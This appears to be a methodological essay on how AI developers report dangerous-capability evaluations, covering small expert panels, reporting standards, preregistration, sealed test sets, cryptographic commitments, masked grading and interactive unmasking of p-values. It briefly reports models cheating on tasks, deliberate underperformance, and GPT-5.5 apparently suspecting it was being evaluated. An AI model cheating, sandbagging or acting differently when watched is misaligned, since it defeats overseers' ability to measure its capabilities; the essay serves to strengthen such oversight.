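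Anthropic relied heavily on human judgement for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises the size of the expert sample. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If all three had found the model unhelpful, and they were a random sample of such experts, the 95% upper bound on the share who would find it helpful would still be 63%. With nine experts, the bound would be 28%. Expert feedback is more detailed than a yes or no, so these bounds understate its value, but a panel this small can easily miss a weakness that only some specialists would notice.

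The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours for the task. The model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They would like Anthropic to give the model more computing resources or show how its score changes as those resources increase.

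Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the token limit it had reported for one test from a million to unlimited, and recorded the change in a log at the front of the card. A reader checking whether the test was demanding enough might have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions. OpenAI's log for GPT-6 Astra similarly records that it updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. These logs show that a test changed after publication, but not which tests a developer tried and abandoned beforehand.

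### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) with feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the developer describes it well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which did not exist when they were published.

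Several of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria would make selection harder to hide. A developer has to state how many items it used and, if it ran only part of a test, how it chose that part. It also has to report an uncertainty measure, the number of runs, the model version and the elicitation methods. For full marks, it must state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before running the test. Partly to discourage cherry-picking, the criteria also call for results from important alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, and a developer that tried none has to say so.

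Under the standard, developers should also state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion. In the example answer, a developer raises its risk rating if a model meets at least three of five conditions, including beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The developer shares this rule with two government institutes before testing. A rule set in advance would be far better than one made up afterwards, but it could still have a high error rate. Suppose a model meets exactly three of the conditions, and the assessment for each has an independent 80% chance of detecting it. The developer would detect all three only 51% of the time (0.8^3), so it would wrongly leave the rating unchanged in almost half of such cases unless an assessment gave a false positive on one of the other two conditions.

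Kaur's reporting template covers more statistics, including the exact number of events and trials, the correlation within groups of similar prompts, and how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the capability. The evaluator also has to specify in advance the smallest effect worth detecting.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is guidance for outside testers, mainly on elicitation. OpenAI wants them to report the tools, the surrounding software, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance at simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with scores still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says a score that is still rising should be treated as performance at the tested budget, not as the model's limit.

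OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for problems that can make a model look too capable, such as cheating and leaked answers, or too weak, such as refusals, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that involved cheating. OpenAI wants evaluators to explain which successes they excluded and why, so that readers can see how much the result depends on that decision.

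The table compares what the three sets of recommendations explicitly require.

| Information | STREAM | Kaur's template | OpenAI's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks or trials | Yes | Yes | Attempts and retries only |
| Interval or other measure of uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elicitation method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision threshold, and whether it was set beforehand | Yes | Partly | No |
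| List of every evaluation run | No | No | No |

The last row shows a serious gap for anyone worried about multiple comparisons. A developer could run 40 evaluations, report only 12 and still get full marks for those 12 under STREAM. Kaur's template covers one category of harm at a time, so a developer could complete it for the categories with good results and leave out the rest. But Kaur also recommends that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria in advance, which would expose a missing category.

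Evaluation Cards do not fill the gap either. Reuel and colleagues based their format on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. They designed the cards to be useful even when many fields are empty, because people seldom adopt long forms that they have to complete by hand. The system collects information that is already public, so it cannot capture an evaluation that a developer never mentions. It leaves commitments made before testing to preregistration.

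### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, comes closest to requiring a full list of evaluations. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, a description of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring answers. But the developer still judges which evaluations are relevant, and the public sees a summary at most.

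California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, imposes a weaker reporting duty. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, but the summaries need not mention every test. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A selective report might break that rule, but someone would have to discover the selection before the rule could be enforced.

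### Reasons for withholding

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Publishing a biology test that shows exactly which step a model can help with may give an attacker useful information, and even naming a pathogen or technique can draw attention to it. McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name and most of the answer in the examples they wrote for STREAM. Details of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

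Publishing tasks can also ruin them, because the questions and answers may enter the training data of later models, or a model with web access may find them during a test. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason. Some elicitation methods are also commercially valuable, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

The time that reporting takes is a weaker reason for leaving information out. Safety teams often work to a tight release schedule, and McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit their standard to information that a careful evaluator already has. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Listing the evaluations would take little time if the testing software already records every run, but reconstructing the list months later from scattered notes could take a long time.

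Deciding which runs to list is difficult. Engineers may run a test hundreds of times while fixing faults, and a list of every failed start would be useless to readers. A workable rule would be to list every scored run on a model the developer was considering for release, including runs it later rejected as faulty, with the reason for each rejection. The developer could group repeated runs of the same test but would have to state how many there were.

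These reasons mostly justify withholding a test's content, but not the fact that it was run. An entry such as "Biology test 14, 60 tasks, excluded because of a grading fault" gives an attacker almost no useful information and cannot contaminate training data. If a developer disclosed that it had run 40 tests, a reader could apply a Bonferroni correction for 40, which raises the number of clean trials needed at a 1% threshold from 299 to 666.

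### A full report to an auditor

A developer could give the complete record to an auditor bound by confidentiality and publish only the list and the auditor's conclusions. The auditor could read the dangerous questions, check the grading and confirm the scores without releasing any of them. Auditors would charge for this work, but one review could save several outside groups from each trying to reconstruct the same evaluation. Part of this arrangement is already in STREAM, under which a developer can show an independent body, such as a government AI institute, any detail too sensitive to publish and include a statement from that body in its report.

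Access for outsiders has improved, though unevenly. METR and Apollo, another organisation that tests AI models, have seen reasoning traces (records of a model's intermediate steps) in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model kept answering correctly even when high scores appeared likely to block its deployment. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the traces showed signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected it was being evaluated. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outside groups review a near-final version for risks such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks.

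The reviewers of that model propose that, at a minimum, an outside assessor see all the non-public data Anthropic used to reach its conclusion and be able to ask follow-up questions. They cite SecureBio's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report as an example. This access would be a large improvement on a public summary, and would probably reveal weak elicitation or an overconfident reading of the results. It would not reliably expose selection, because an evaluation the developer ran and ignored is not part of the data it used. To check for selection, the assessor needs a record of everything the developer ran, preferably taken from the testing system itself, and a way to check it against an independent source such as the developer's computing logs.

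The auditor's public statement could then be short, giving the number of evaluations in each domain, the number whose results the developer left out of its report, and whether any of those omitted results suggested a dangerous capability. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, which is harder if the developer chooses and pays it, or can end its access after an unwelcome finding. A government institute is not paid by the developer, but it may depend on the developer's goodwill for access unless the law guarantees it.

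## Preregistration and sealed test sets

A preregistration is a dated public record of a developer's hypotheses, tests and decision rules, filed before the data exist. It removes much of the work an auditor would otherwise have to do after the testing to find out which evaluations the developer ran and why it reported only some of them. If the developer registers one version of an evaluation, only that version's result can support its claim. The choice of version then no longer depends on the result, so the test's stated error rate is correct again.

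Preregistration also lets readers spot departures from the plan, such as the keyword search in an earlier version of Gringras's paper. Psychologists, medical researchers and economists now preregister many of their studies, but Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

### A model entry

Kaur recommends preregistering the harm categories, the rates the test should detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs a more detailed registration, because a developer can exploit any choice the registration leaves open. The table shows an invented registration entry for one cyber capability.

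| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into an unfamiliar server and copying a protected file, without human help |
| Model | The release candidate, in a version that does not refuse |
| Threshold rate | 5% of tasks solved within ten attempts |
| Tasks | 222 unpublished tasks from an outside institute, each based on a different software flaw |
| Elicitation | The strongest prompt and tools that engineers find in 200 hours on practice tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt |
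| Positive control | A model known to have the capability must solve at least 10 of 50 similar tasks, or the test is void |
| Grading | A program checks for the file, and two outside reviewers check each success for cheating without knowing the total |
| Exclusions | Reviewers may replace faulty tasks from a reserve list, but only before the model attempts them |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the fifth success, or after all 222 tasks |
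| Family | Four cyber capabilities, each with its own absence claim |
| Correction | Bonferroni, which gives this test a level of 1.25% |
| Decision rule | Claim absence after four successes or fewer, and otherwise keep the full cyber safeguards |
| Publication | The institute publishes the result within 30 days, whatever it is |

If the tasks are independent, a model exactly at the threshold passes this test 1.2% of the time, and a model with a true success rate of 1% passes 93% of the time. If the developer could dismiss up to two successes as cheating after seeing the total, a model at the threshold would pass 7% of the time instead of 1.2%.

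The entry should also justify the significance level. Kaur bases the strength of evidence a test must provide on how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is safe. The result must then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100. A pass in the model entry shifts them by a factor of about 74 (0.926/0.0125) when the alternatives are true rates of 1% and 5%, so this evaluator would need a somewhat stricter test.

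The elicitation row is the hardest to fill in because nobody knows the best prompt before trying several. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) address a similar problem by having researchers register twice. Researchers first register the question, the outcome, the measure of success and how they will construct the test set. They then experiment freely on training and validation data, register again, and use the test set once. The first registration matters because exploration can change the question. In one example, a model predicted with almost 100% accuracy whether a social-media post would get at least ten reposts. When the task was predicting the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

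A cyber evaluator could likewise register everything except the final prompt and tools, use practice tasks to find the strongest combination, register it, and only then open the test tasks. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers try their preregistration template on an exercise, and several of the researchers might have produced biased estimates without it.

### Testing before registering

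Preregistration works in a drug trial because the patients have not yet taken the drug, but a developer can test an existing language model overnight. It could run the evaluation in secret, see that the model passes, and then register the plan. The registration date would be genuine, but the developer would have chosen the plan already knowing the result. Even without access to the test tasks, the developer could try ten set-ups on similar tasks and register the one on which the model performs worst.

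Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that does not exist yet. A researcher develops the analysis on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released after registration. In the period they studied, the median wait was about ten days.

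They tested the idea on annotation, in which researchers use a model to label data and draw conclusions from the labels. One task was to identify AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed were all written by humans. The other was to judge which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. Across the 100 pairs of days, neither the first nor the second day was lower on average. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four developers. They counted a result as false if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

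On the review task, 17 of 23 false results (73.9%) did not appear on the next model, and on the diary task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. The registration did not list GPT-5.4 among the pilot models, but this does not weaken the result, because all five false results would have disappeared with GPT-5.3 as the earlier model.

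Chance explains much of the diary figure. A model guessing at random has about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times in 100. If every model were guessing independently, 69% of the false results would therefore disappear on the next model, close to the 72.7% observed. Only two results reached 59%, the level needed for significance in a one-sided test at 5%, and neither did so on the next model. Removing chance results is useful because selective researchers exploit them too, but fresh data on the same model would also have removed many of them.

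Registration still adds something beyond waiting for new models. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search configurations could still have found one. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who registered the configuration most likely to succeed, at least 60% of false results failed to transfer. With models from only one developer, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these groups were very small.

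The researchers in this design cannot influence the next model or test it before release, but its developer can do both. A developer has working checkpoints well before release, so it would have to register before the first one it could test. Even then, it could train the model on tasks like the registered ones until the score fell.

A failed transfer also means something different in a danger test than in annotation, where it removes an effect that was never real. If a prompt that draws out hacking ability in one model fails on the next, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the next model lacks the ability. A registration for a future model should therefore specify how much effort goes into finding the best prompt, rather than the prompt itself. With that change, a government institute could use the protocol to register a test for a developer's next model before getting access to it.

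Researchers who test existing models can at least reserve some of them for the final run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage by AI agents, named three models in advance and barred any earlier use of them. If the researchers repaired the testing software after one of those models had run, they had to restart with a fresh model. Outsiders cannot verify that nobody tried the models earlier.

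### Sealed test sets

Developers cannot prepare a model for specific test tasks they have never seen. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an exam for language models that works like a school olympiad. An organising committee collects tasks and publishes the rules, but keeps even the types of task secret. It freezes the tasks before any model takes the exam, and developers commit to a model version before they learn the content. The committee then runs all the models with the same software and publishes the tasks and code afterwards. If the tasks are dangerous, it could show them to an auditor instead of publishing them.

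If the committee finds a scoring fault, it has to disclose it, repair it and rerun every model. This would stop an evaluator from looking for faults only when a model seems dangerous, provided the rule also covers faults that lower a score.

Cruz and Aji acknowledge that sealing does not stop a developer from trying many versions in private and submitting one. A developer could use its own hacking tasks to find a weak checkpoint, which would probably also do badly on the sealed tasks. The committee can prevent this by testing the version the developer will release. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could also change it during the exam. Repeating a few tasks may reveal such a change but can also miss it. The proposal has not yet had a trial run. A small committee may also choose tasks that miss the dangerous part of a capability.

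Sealed tasks also have to reach the model somehow. If an outside tester sends them through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives them in readable form and could use them in later training. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, avoid this with a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The procedure has four main steps:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both check a signed record of the software running in it.
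2. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the tasks, both in encrypted form.
3. Each party inspects and approves the other's code, which may have hidden parts as long as these cannot send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

In a pilot, testers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. The prompts covered hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The pilot showed that the procedure can work with a commercial model, but outsiders still had to trust Google. The testers could not inspect all the code that ran the model, and Google's own services signed and verified the record of the software. The enclave's protection also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against a user, and in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider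 and the model's owner.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses a defence against leaks that takes less work. Its generators produce the test questions from a secret key, so if the questions leak, a new key produces new ones. This works well for calculations, but hacking tasks from one generator might share a single trick, in which case a developer that had seen the old tasks could train a model to solve the new ones.

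### Committing to tasks and results

Outsiders also need to know that the evaluator didn't change the sealed tasks after seeing the scores. A cryptographic commitment lets her prove this without publishing them in advance:

1. She puts the tasks, the grading program and the plan in one file, and adds a long random string.
2. She runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns it into a code of 64 characters. Even a one-letter change to the file would give a different code.
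3. She publishes the code before testing starts.
4. After the test, she gives the file to the public or to an auditor.
5. Anyone with the file can calculate the code again. If it matches the published one, the file is the original.

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), this is secure because the code reveals nothing about the file (hiding) and nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches the same code (binding). Hiding requires the random string when the file has few possible contents. For example, a score on 222 tasks has only 223 possible values, so without the string, anyone could hash all of them and see which one matched.

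A commitment protects only the contents of the file it covers. *MedPhysBench* has one code for the values behind its 1,200 test questions and separate codes for the software that determines how the questions are worded and graded. If the commitment had covered only the values, someone could have changed how strictly the answers were graded without violating it.

Evaluators can commit to results in the same way. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a design in which an AI judge commits to a score before learning which model wrote the answer, then reveals the score for checking. A developer could commit to each internal test result on the day it arrives and let an auditor open the files later. The developer could not then alter an alarming score, though it could still fail to commit to one. Committing to the model's weights would let an auditor check that the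 developer released the version it tested.

*Hashmarks* (2023) uses hashes to keep dangerous answers secret. The evaluator publishes a question with the hash of its answer, and a tester checks whether the model's answer has the same hash. Publishing the hash is risky when there are few plausible answers, because an attacker can hash them all and learn which is correct. *Hashmarks* describes the balance between checking knowledge and revealing it as imperfect.

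### Parallel evaluations and unpublished studies

A developer could privately register ten versions of the model entry, each with its own tasks, and publish only one that passes. Each registration would be genuine, but a model at the threshold would pass at least one version about 12% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that registries have some defences. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and the Open Science Framework makes entries public after an embargo. Neither helps if the developer publishes only a hash on its own website, because nobody can tell how many other hashes it has made.

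A developer can also register a study and never publish it. If the entry is public, readers can at least see that the result is missing. In the model entry, the outside institute publishes the result, so the developer cannot suppress it on its own.

If only registered tests can support a claim that a model lacks a capability, a developer gains nothing by running extra tests until one finds no sign of it. Preregistration is less effective against a developer that runs a stronger test in private, finds the capability, and publishes only the registered test that missed it. Detecting this requires a record of every test the developer ran.

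| Measure | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public preregistration | Changing the plan unnoticed after seeing results | Secret testing beforehand, or a hidden parallel evaluation |
| Registration for the next model | Outsiders fitting the plan to the model they will test | Secret testing by the developer that trains the model |
| Sealed tasks held by a third party | Rehearsing or training on the exact tasks | Submitting a weak checkpoint or using weak elicitation |
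| Commitment to tasks | Changing the tasks or grader after the test | Badly chosen tasks |
| Commitment to results | Altering a recorded score | Leaving a score out, or recording a false one |

### Better elicitation found during testing

A fixed plan can seem risky in a safety test. If an engineer discovers halfway through that a new tool makes the model far better at hacking, an evaluator who sticks to the registered set-up will underestimate the danger. Like Barnett and Thiergart, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that tests usually establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, which is a good reason to keep looking for stronger ones.

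Preregistration allows this search but limits how the developer can use the results. A test that follows the registered plan is confirmatory and can support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Any other analysis is exploratory. Exploratory findings can justify concern at any time, but they can support a claim of absence only after a new confirmatory test confirms them.

Suppose the model passes by solving only two of the 222 registered tasks, but solves six of 30 practice tasks when an engineer gives it a new debugging tool. The developer should withhold the absence claim at once, even though nobody registered the experiment with the tool. To make the claim later, the developer would have to register the tool and test the model on 222 new tasks. It would not need to correct for the earlier test if the model has to pass both. But if the model had failed the first test, a second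 would add another chance of false certification, and the developer would have to split the 1.25% between the two tests.

Gringras had to change a registered plan after discovering that the items meant to measure sycophancy did not. Gringras added new items in a dated addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison. The first results prompted a later experiment on question formats, so Gringras labelled it exploratory, even though its design was fixed before it ran.

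Other researchers have set stricter rules for changes. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), any correction to the plan requires a new version with its own hash, and the change must be reported with the results. The plan for one study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reduces every claim to "descriptive only" after any recorded deviation, and the researchers applied this rule to their own results. For a claim that a model lacks a capability, this strict rule makes sense if the deviation could have affected the score, but applying it to trivial changes might tempt people not to record them.

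An amendment is also less independent than a new plan if its author has already seen related results. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) amended a registration about 15 hours after filing it, before the new version of the model had made any test predictions. But an earlier version had already been run on the same test, and its results had influenced three of the choices. Li disclosed this, so readers can discount the second result. A developer preparing to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability could avoid the problem by using new tasks.

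Because fresh tests are expensive, developers have a reason not to look for better elicitation. An engineer who finds a stronger tool a week before release may force the company to obtain 222 more tasks and delay the launch. The plan can weaken this incentive by requiring a minimum amount of exploration and a second sealed set held in reserve. Outside testers could also do some of the exploring, since they have less to lose from a delay.

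## Masked and unmasked evaluation

Even with a registered plan and a sealed test set, graders still have to judge the outputs, and analysts still want to look at the data before choosing which tests to focus on. Masking withholds part of the information until they have decided. Masked grading hides which model or condition produced an output. Masked p-values hide part of each test's result from the analyst choosing among the tests.

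### Masked grading

A grader may have to decide whether a laboratory protocol would work, or whether a partial break-in counts as a success. If she knows the output came from a model her company hopes to release, she may tend to mark doubtful cases as failures. The 50-attempt break-in test wrongly certifies a model whose true success rate is at the 10% threshold 3.4% of the time. If the grader rejects one in five genuine successes, the measured rate drops to 8% and false certifications rise to 8.3%. Running more attempts makes this worse, because the results then cluster more tightly around 8% instead of the true 10%.

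The graders in the uplift trials by OpenAI and by Hong and colleagues worked without knowing who had used a model. For automated tests, Gringras sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. A program cleans each response. It removes the model's references to itself and traces of the scaffold, such as tool calls, code blocks and markers of step-by-step reasoning.
2. Each response receives a random identifier. A separate file links the identifiers to the experimental conditions, and the researcher publishes a hash of that file before scoring begins.
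3. The judge sees only the prompt and the cleaned response. It classifies the response as safe or unsafe, rates its confidence from one to five, and may add a reason.
4. For a tenth of the responses, the judge also guesses which scaffold produced them. If it guesses better than chance, the masking has failed, and the researcher adds an analysis of the responses on which it guessed wrong.
5. After locking the scores and checking the hashes, the researcher links the identifiers to the conditions again.

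The procedure applied to the 12,000 responses (19.1% of the total) scored by a judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These responses came from tests of unnecessary refusals. For the rest, a program extracted the multiple-choice answer by a fixed rule, which can make errors but is not affected by the name of the model being tested.

Step four relies partly on Bang's Blinding Index, which runs from −1 to 1. With two conditions, it is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so a judge who is right 70% of the time scores 0.4 and one who guesses at random scores about zero. Results from the fallback analysis may not hold for other responses, because responses whose origin the judge guesses wrong are probably atypical of their condition.

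Masking also doesn't resolve disagreement over what counts as a success. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2's agreement with the original scores when it rescored a sample of 200 responses was 0.93 for the bias questions and 0.95 for the truthfulness questions. Agreement was only 0.54 for the refusal test, the one whose responses needed a judge.

No model in the study scored its own responses, but Gemini 3 Flash scored those of Gemini 3 Pro, which is from the same company. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), whom Pardasani and Singh cite, found that some models give higher scores to their own outputs and to those of related models. This bias could persist even when a model's name is removed, because its style may still be familiar to the model doing the scoring.

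An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would have to change the cleaning step. In a hacking task the code may be the answer, so a program that strips code blocks could delete it. Reviewers who check for cheating also need the full record of what the model did. The published hash stops the researcher from altering the file of identifiers but not from reading it, so a person outside the project should hold the file if human graders are involved.

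Analysts can work masked as well. In a comparison, a colleague can label the groups A and B until the analysts have settled their exclusions and methods. Relabelling achieves little in an absence test, which involves only one model, because everyone knows that excluding a success helps the developer's case. The analyst can instead decide which tasks were faulty without seeing whether the model solved them. Evaluators can also mix the model's outputs with those of a positive control and a much weaker model, so that the grader cannot tell whose output she is reading. Her scores for the positive control then show how many genuine successes she recognises.

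None of this stops the model itself from behaving differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem separately.

### The same answers with and without a name

Pardasani and Singh tested whether models score an answer differently when they see which model wrote it. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models then scored each stored answer with and without its author's name. None scored its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and author. Because the answers were identical in both conditions, any change in score had to come from the name or from the judge's inconsistency.

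The table gives the results that Pardasani and Singh emphasise. The last column adds a Bonferroni correction for the 18 pairs, which they did not apply.

| Questions | Judge | Author | Change in score when named | p-value | Corrected for 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factual | Qwen3 32B | GPT OSS 120B | +1.41 | 0.031 | 0.56 |
| All political and preference | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT OSS 120B | +0.94 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
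| All political and preference | GPT OSS 120B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.93 | 0.046 | 0.82 |
| Political only | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT OSS 120B | +1.56 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Rivalry over computer chips | GLM 5.1 | Sarvam M | +7.00 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| Rivalry over computer chips | Qwen3 32B | Sarvam M | +5.20 | 0.043 | 0.77 |

They conclude that names hardly matter for factual questions and matter a good deal for politically sensitive ones. The evidence for this is thin. No result in the table stays significant after the correction. Three of the 36 comparisons across the factual, political and preference questions had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about two on average, and would produce three or more about 27% of the time if the comparisons were independent. On the political and preference questions, naming the author raised the average score in ten pairs and lowered it in eight. The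 printed formula for the gap also has the opposite sign from the text, so the direction of every effect depends on the verbal description.

Pardasani and Singh call the work a pilot and say that the marginal results need larger studies. A repeat should include a second round of anonymous scoring, to show how much a judge's scores vary when nothing has changed. But a developer doesn't have to wait for proof that graders are biased before hiding names from them, because doing so takes little effort and a biased grader can seriously weaken a claim that a capability is absent.

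### Measuring a grader's bias

The same design works on real evaluations. An evaluator has each output graded twice, once with masking and once without, and compares the two grades. In this invented example, a model made 400 attempts at a task with a threshold rate of 10%.

| | Unmasked grade: success | Unmasked grade: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Masked grade: success | 22 | 14 |
| Masked grade: failure | 4 | 360 |

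The model succeeded 36 times with masking and 26 times without it, so the estimated bias is −10/400, or −2.5 percentage points. Only the 18 outputs with different grades provide evidence about the direction of bias. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four or fewer of the 18 would go upwards only 1.5% of the time.

The bias changes the conclusion here. With the unmasked grades, the p-value is about 0.01, low enough to certify that the capability is absent, but it rises to about 0.28 with the masked grades, which is too high. The developer should base its claim on the masked grades and use the unmasked grades only to measure the bias.

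People remember what they have read, so the masked and unmasked grades should come from different people, assigned at random. A judge model can give both sets of grades if it uses a fresh session for each. Some differences between the two sets may be legitimate, because a grader who knows which tools the model had may spot cheating that a masked grader misses. An evaluator should therefore read the 18 disputed outputs before attributing the whole gap to bias.

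A comparison can find no significant bias even when the grading is biased enough to change the evaluation's result. With 100 outputs, a grader who turned four of eight successes into failures would let the model pass a test with a 10% threshold, yet the p-value for bias would be 0.06. The evaluator should therefore report an upper bound on the bias. If five of 400 grades had changed in each direction, the 95% upper bound on the net loss of successes would be about 1.3 percentage points.

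### Hiding part of a p-value

An analyst with many test results would like to look at them before deciding which to focus on. Ordinary corrections such as Holm's and Šidák's don't allow this because they have to be fixed in advance. *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking* (Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman, 2021) describes a method that lets the analyst look at part of each result and change her strategy as she goes, while still limiting the familywise error rate. The method builds on an idea that Lihua Lei and William Fithian introduced in 2018 for controlling the false discovery rate.

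Their test splits each p-value, P, into a visible masked value, g, and a hidden bit, h. The split depends on a cutoff p*, which the analyst fixes beforehand:

h = +1 if P < p*, and −1 otherwise

g = P if P < p*, and (1 − P) × p*/(1 − p*) otherwise

With p* at 0.025, the multiplier p*/(1 − p*) is 1/39. A masked value of 0.010 may therefore come from P = 0.01 or from P = 0.61, because (1 − 0.61)/39 is also 0.010. The analyst can't tell from the masked value whether there is good evidence of absence or none.

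If the model is exactly at the threshold, P is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and she learns nothing about h from g. The formula compresses the range above 0.025 by a factor of 39, so a narrow band of masked values around 0.010 corresponds to two bands of p-values, one of the same width around 0.01 and one 39 times as wide around 0.61. The chance that P came from the lower band is therefore 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and it is the same for every other masked value. If the capability is absent, small p-values are much more common, so a small masked value is a useful hint that P is below 0.025.

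The analyst starts with all the tests on her list and drops them one at a time, beginning with those where she thinks the model has the capability. She can use the masked values, any statistical model, and outside knowledge. Each time she drops a test, she learns its full p-value, which may change her view of the others. She can never certify absence for a test she has dropped. She stops when

1 − (1 − p*)^(r + 1) ≤ α

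where r is the number of tests still on the list with h = −1. She then certifies absence for the remaining tests with h = +1. With α = 0.05 and p* = 0.025, the left side is 7.3% when r is 2 and 4.9% when r is 1, so testing stops once at most one −1 remains.

To follow the proof, imagine that she continued until she had dropped every test, and then read her list from the last test dropped to the first. The tests that remain when the procedure stops are those before the second −1 on this reversed list. For each capability the model really has, the hidden bit has at most a 2.5% chance of being +1, and her choices cannot change that, because she placed each test in the order without seeing its bit. A false certification requires a +1 among these bits before the second −1 among them, and the probability of that is at most 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%. Bits of −1 for capabilities the model lacks can only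 shorten the list of remaining tests.

### A grid of twelve tests

A developer could use this method on a grid of capability domains. In the invented example below, an outside institute has tested a model at three levels of difficulty in four domains, and acts as custodian of the results. The analyst sees the masked values, while the custodian keeps the p-values shown in brackets.

| Level | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking | AI research |
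|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.0100 (0.61) | 0.0167 (0.35) | 0.0005 (0.98) | 0.0200 (0.22) |
| Intermediate | 0.0120 (0.012) | 0.0180 (0.018) | 0.0136 (0.47) | 0.0233 (0.09) |
| Advanced | 0.0040 (0.004) | 0.0100 (0.010) | 0.0210 (0.021) | 0.0150 (0.015) |

Six tests have a hidden bit of −1, so the error estimate starts at 16%. The analyst drops the row of basic capabilities first, because a model is most likely to have those. The custodian reveals the row's four p-values and tells her to continue, since two bits of −1 remain and the estimate is 7.3%. She next drops intermediate AI research, which has the largest masked value left. One −1 now remains, and the custodian tells her to stop. The developer can claim absence for all four advanced capabilities and for intermediate biology and chemistry, but not for intermediate hacking, even though it is still on the list.

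Holm's procedure would certify only advanced biology. The interactive test certifies more because the analyst used what she knew about the levels in the grid. If she had ignored the levels and dropped the largest masked values first, she would have ended with one or two certificates, depending on which of the two cells showing 0.0100 she dropped first. Bad outside knowledge reduces the number of certificates but doesn't raise the error rate.

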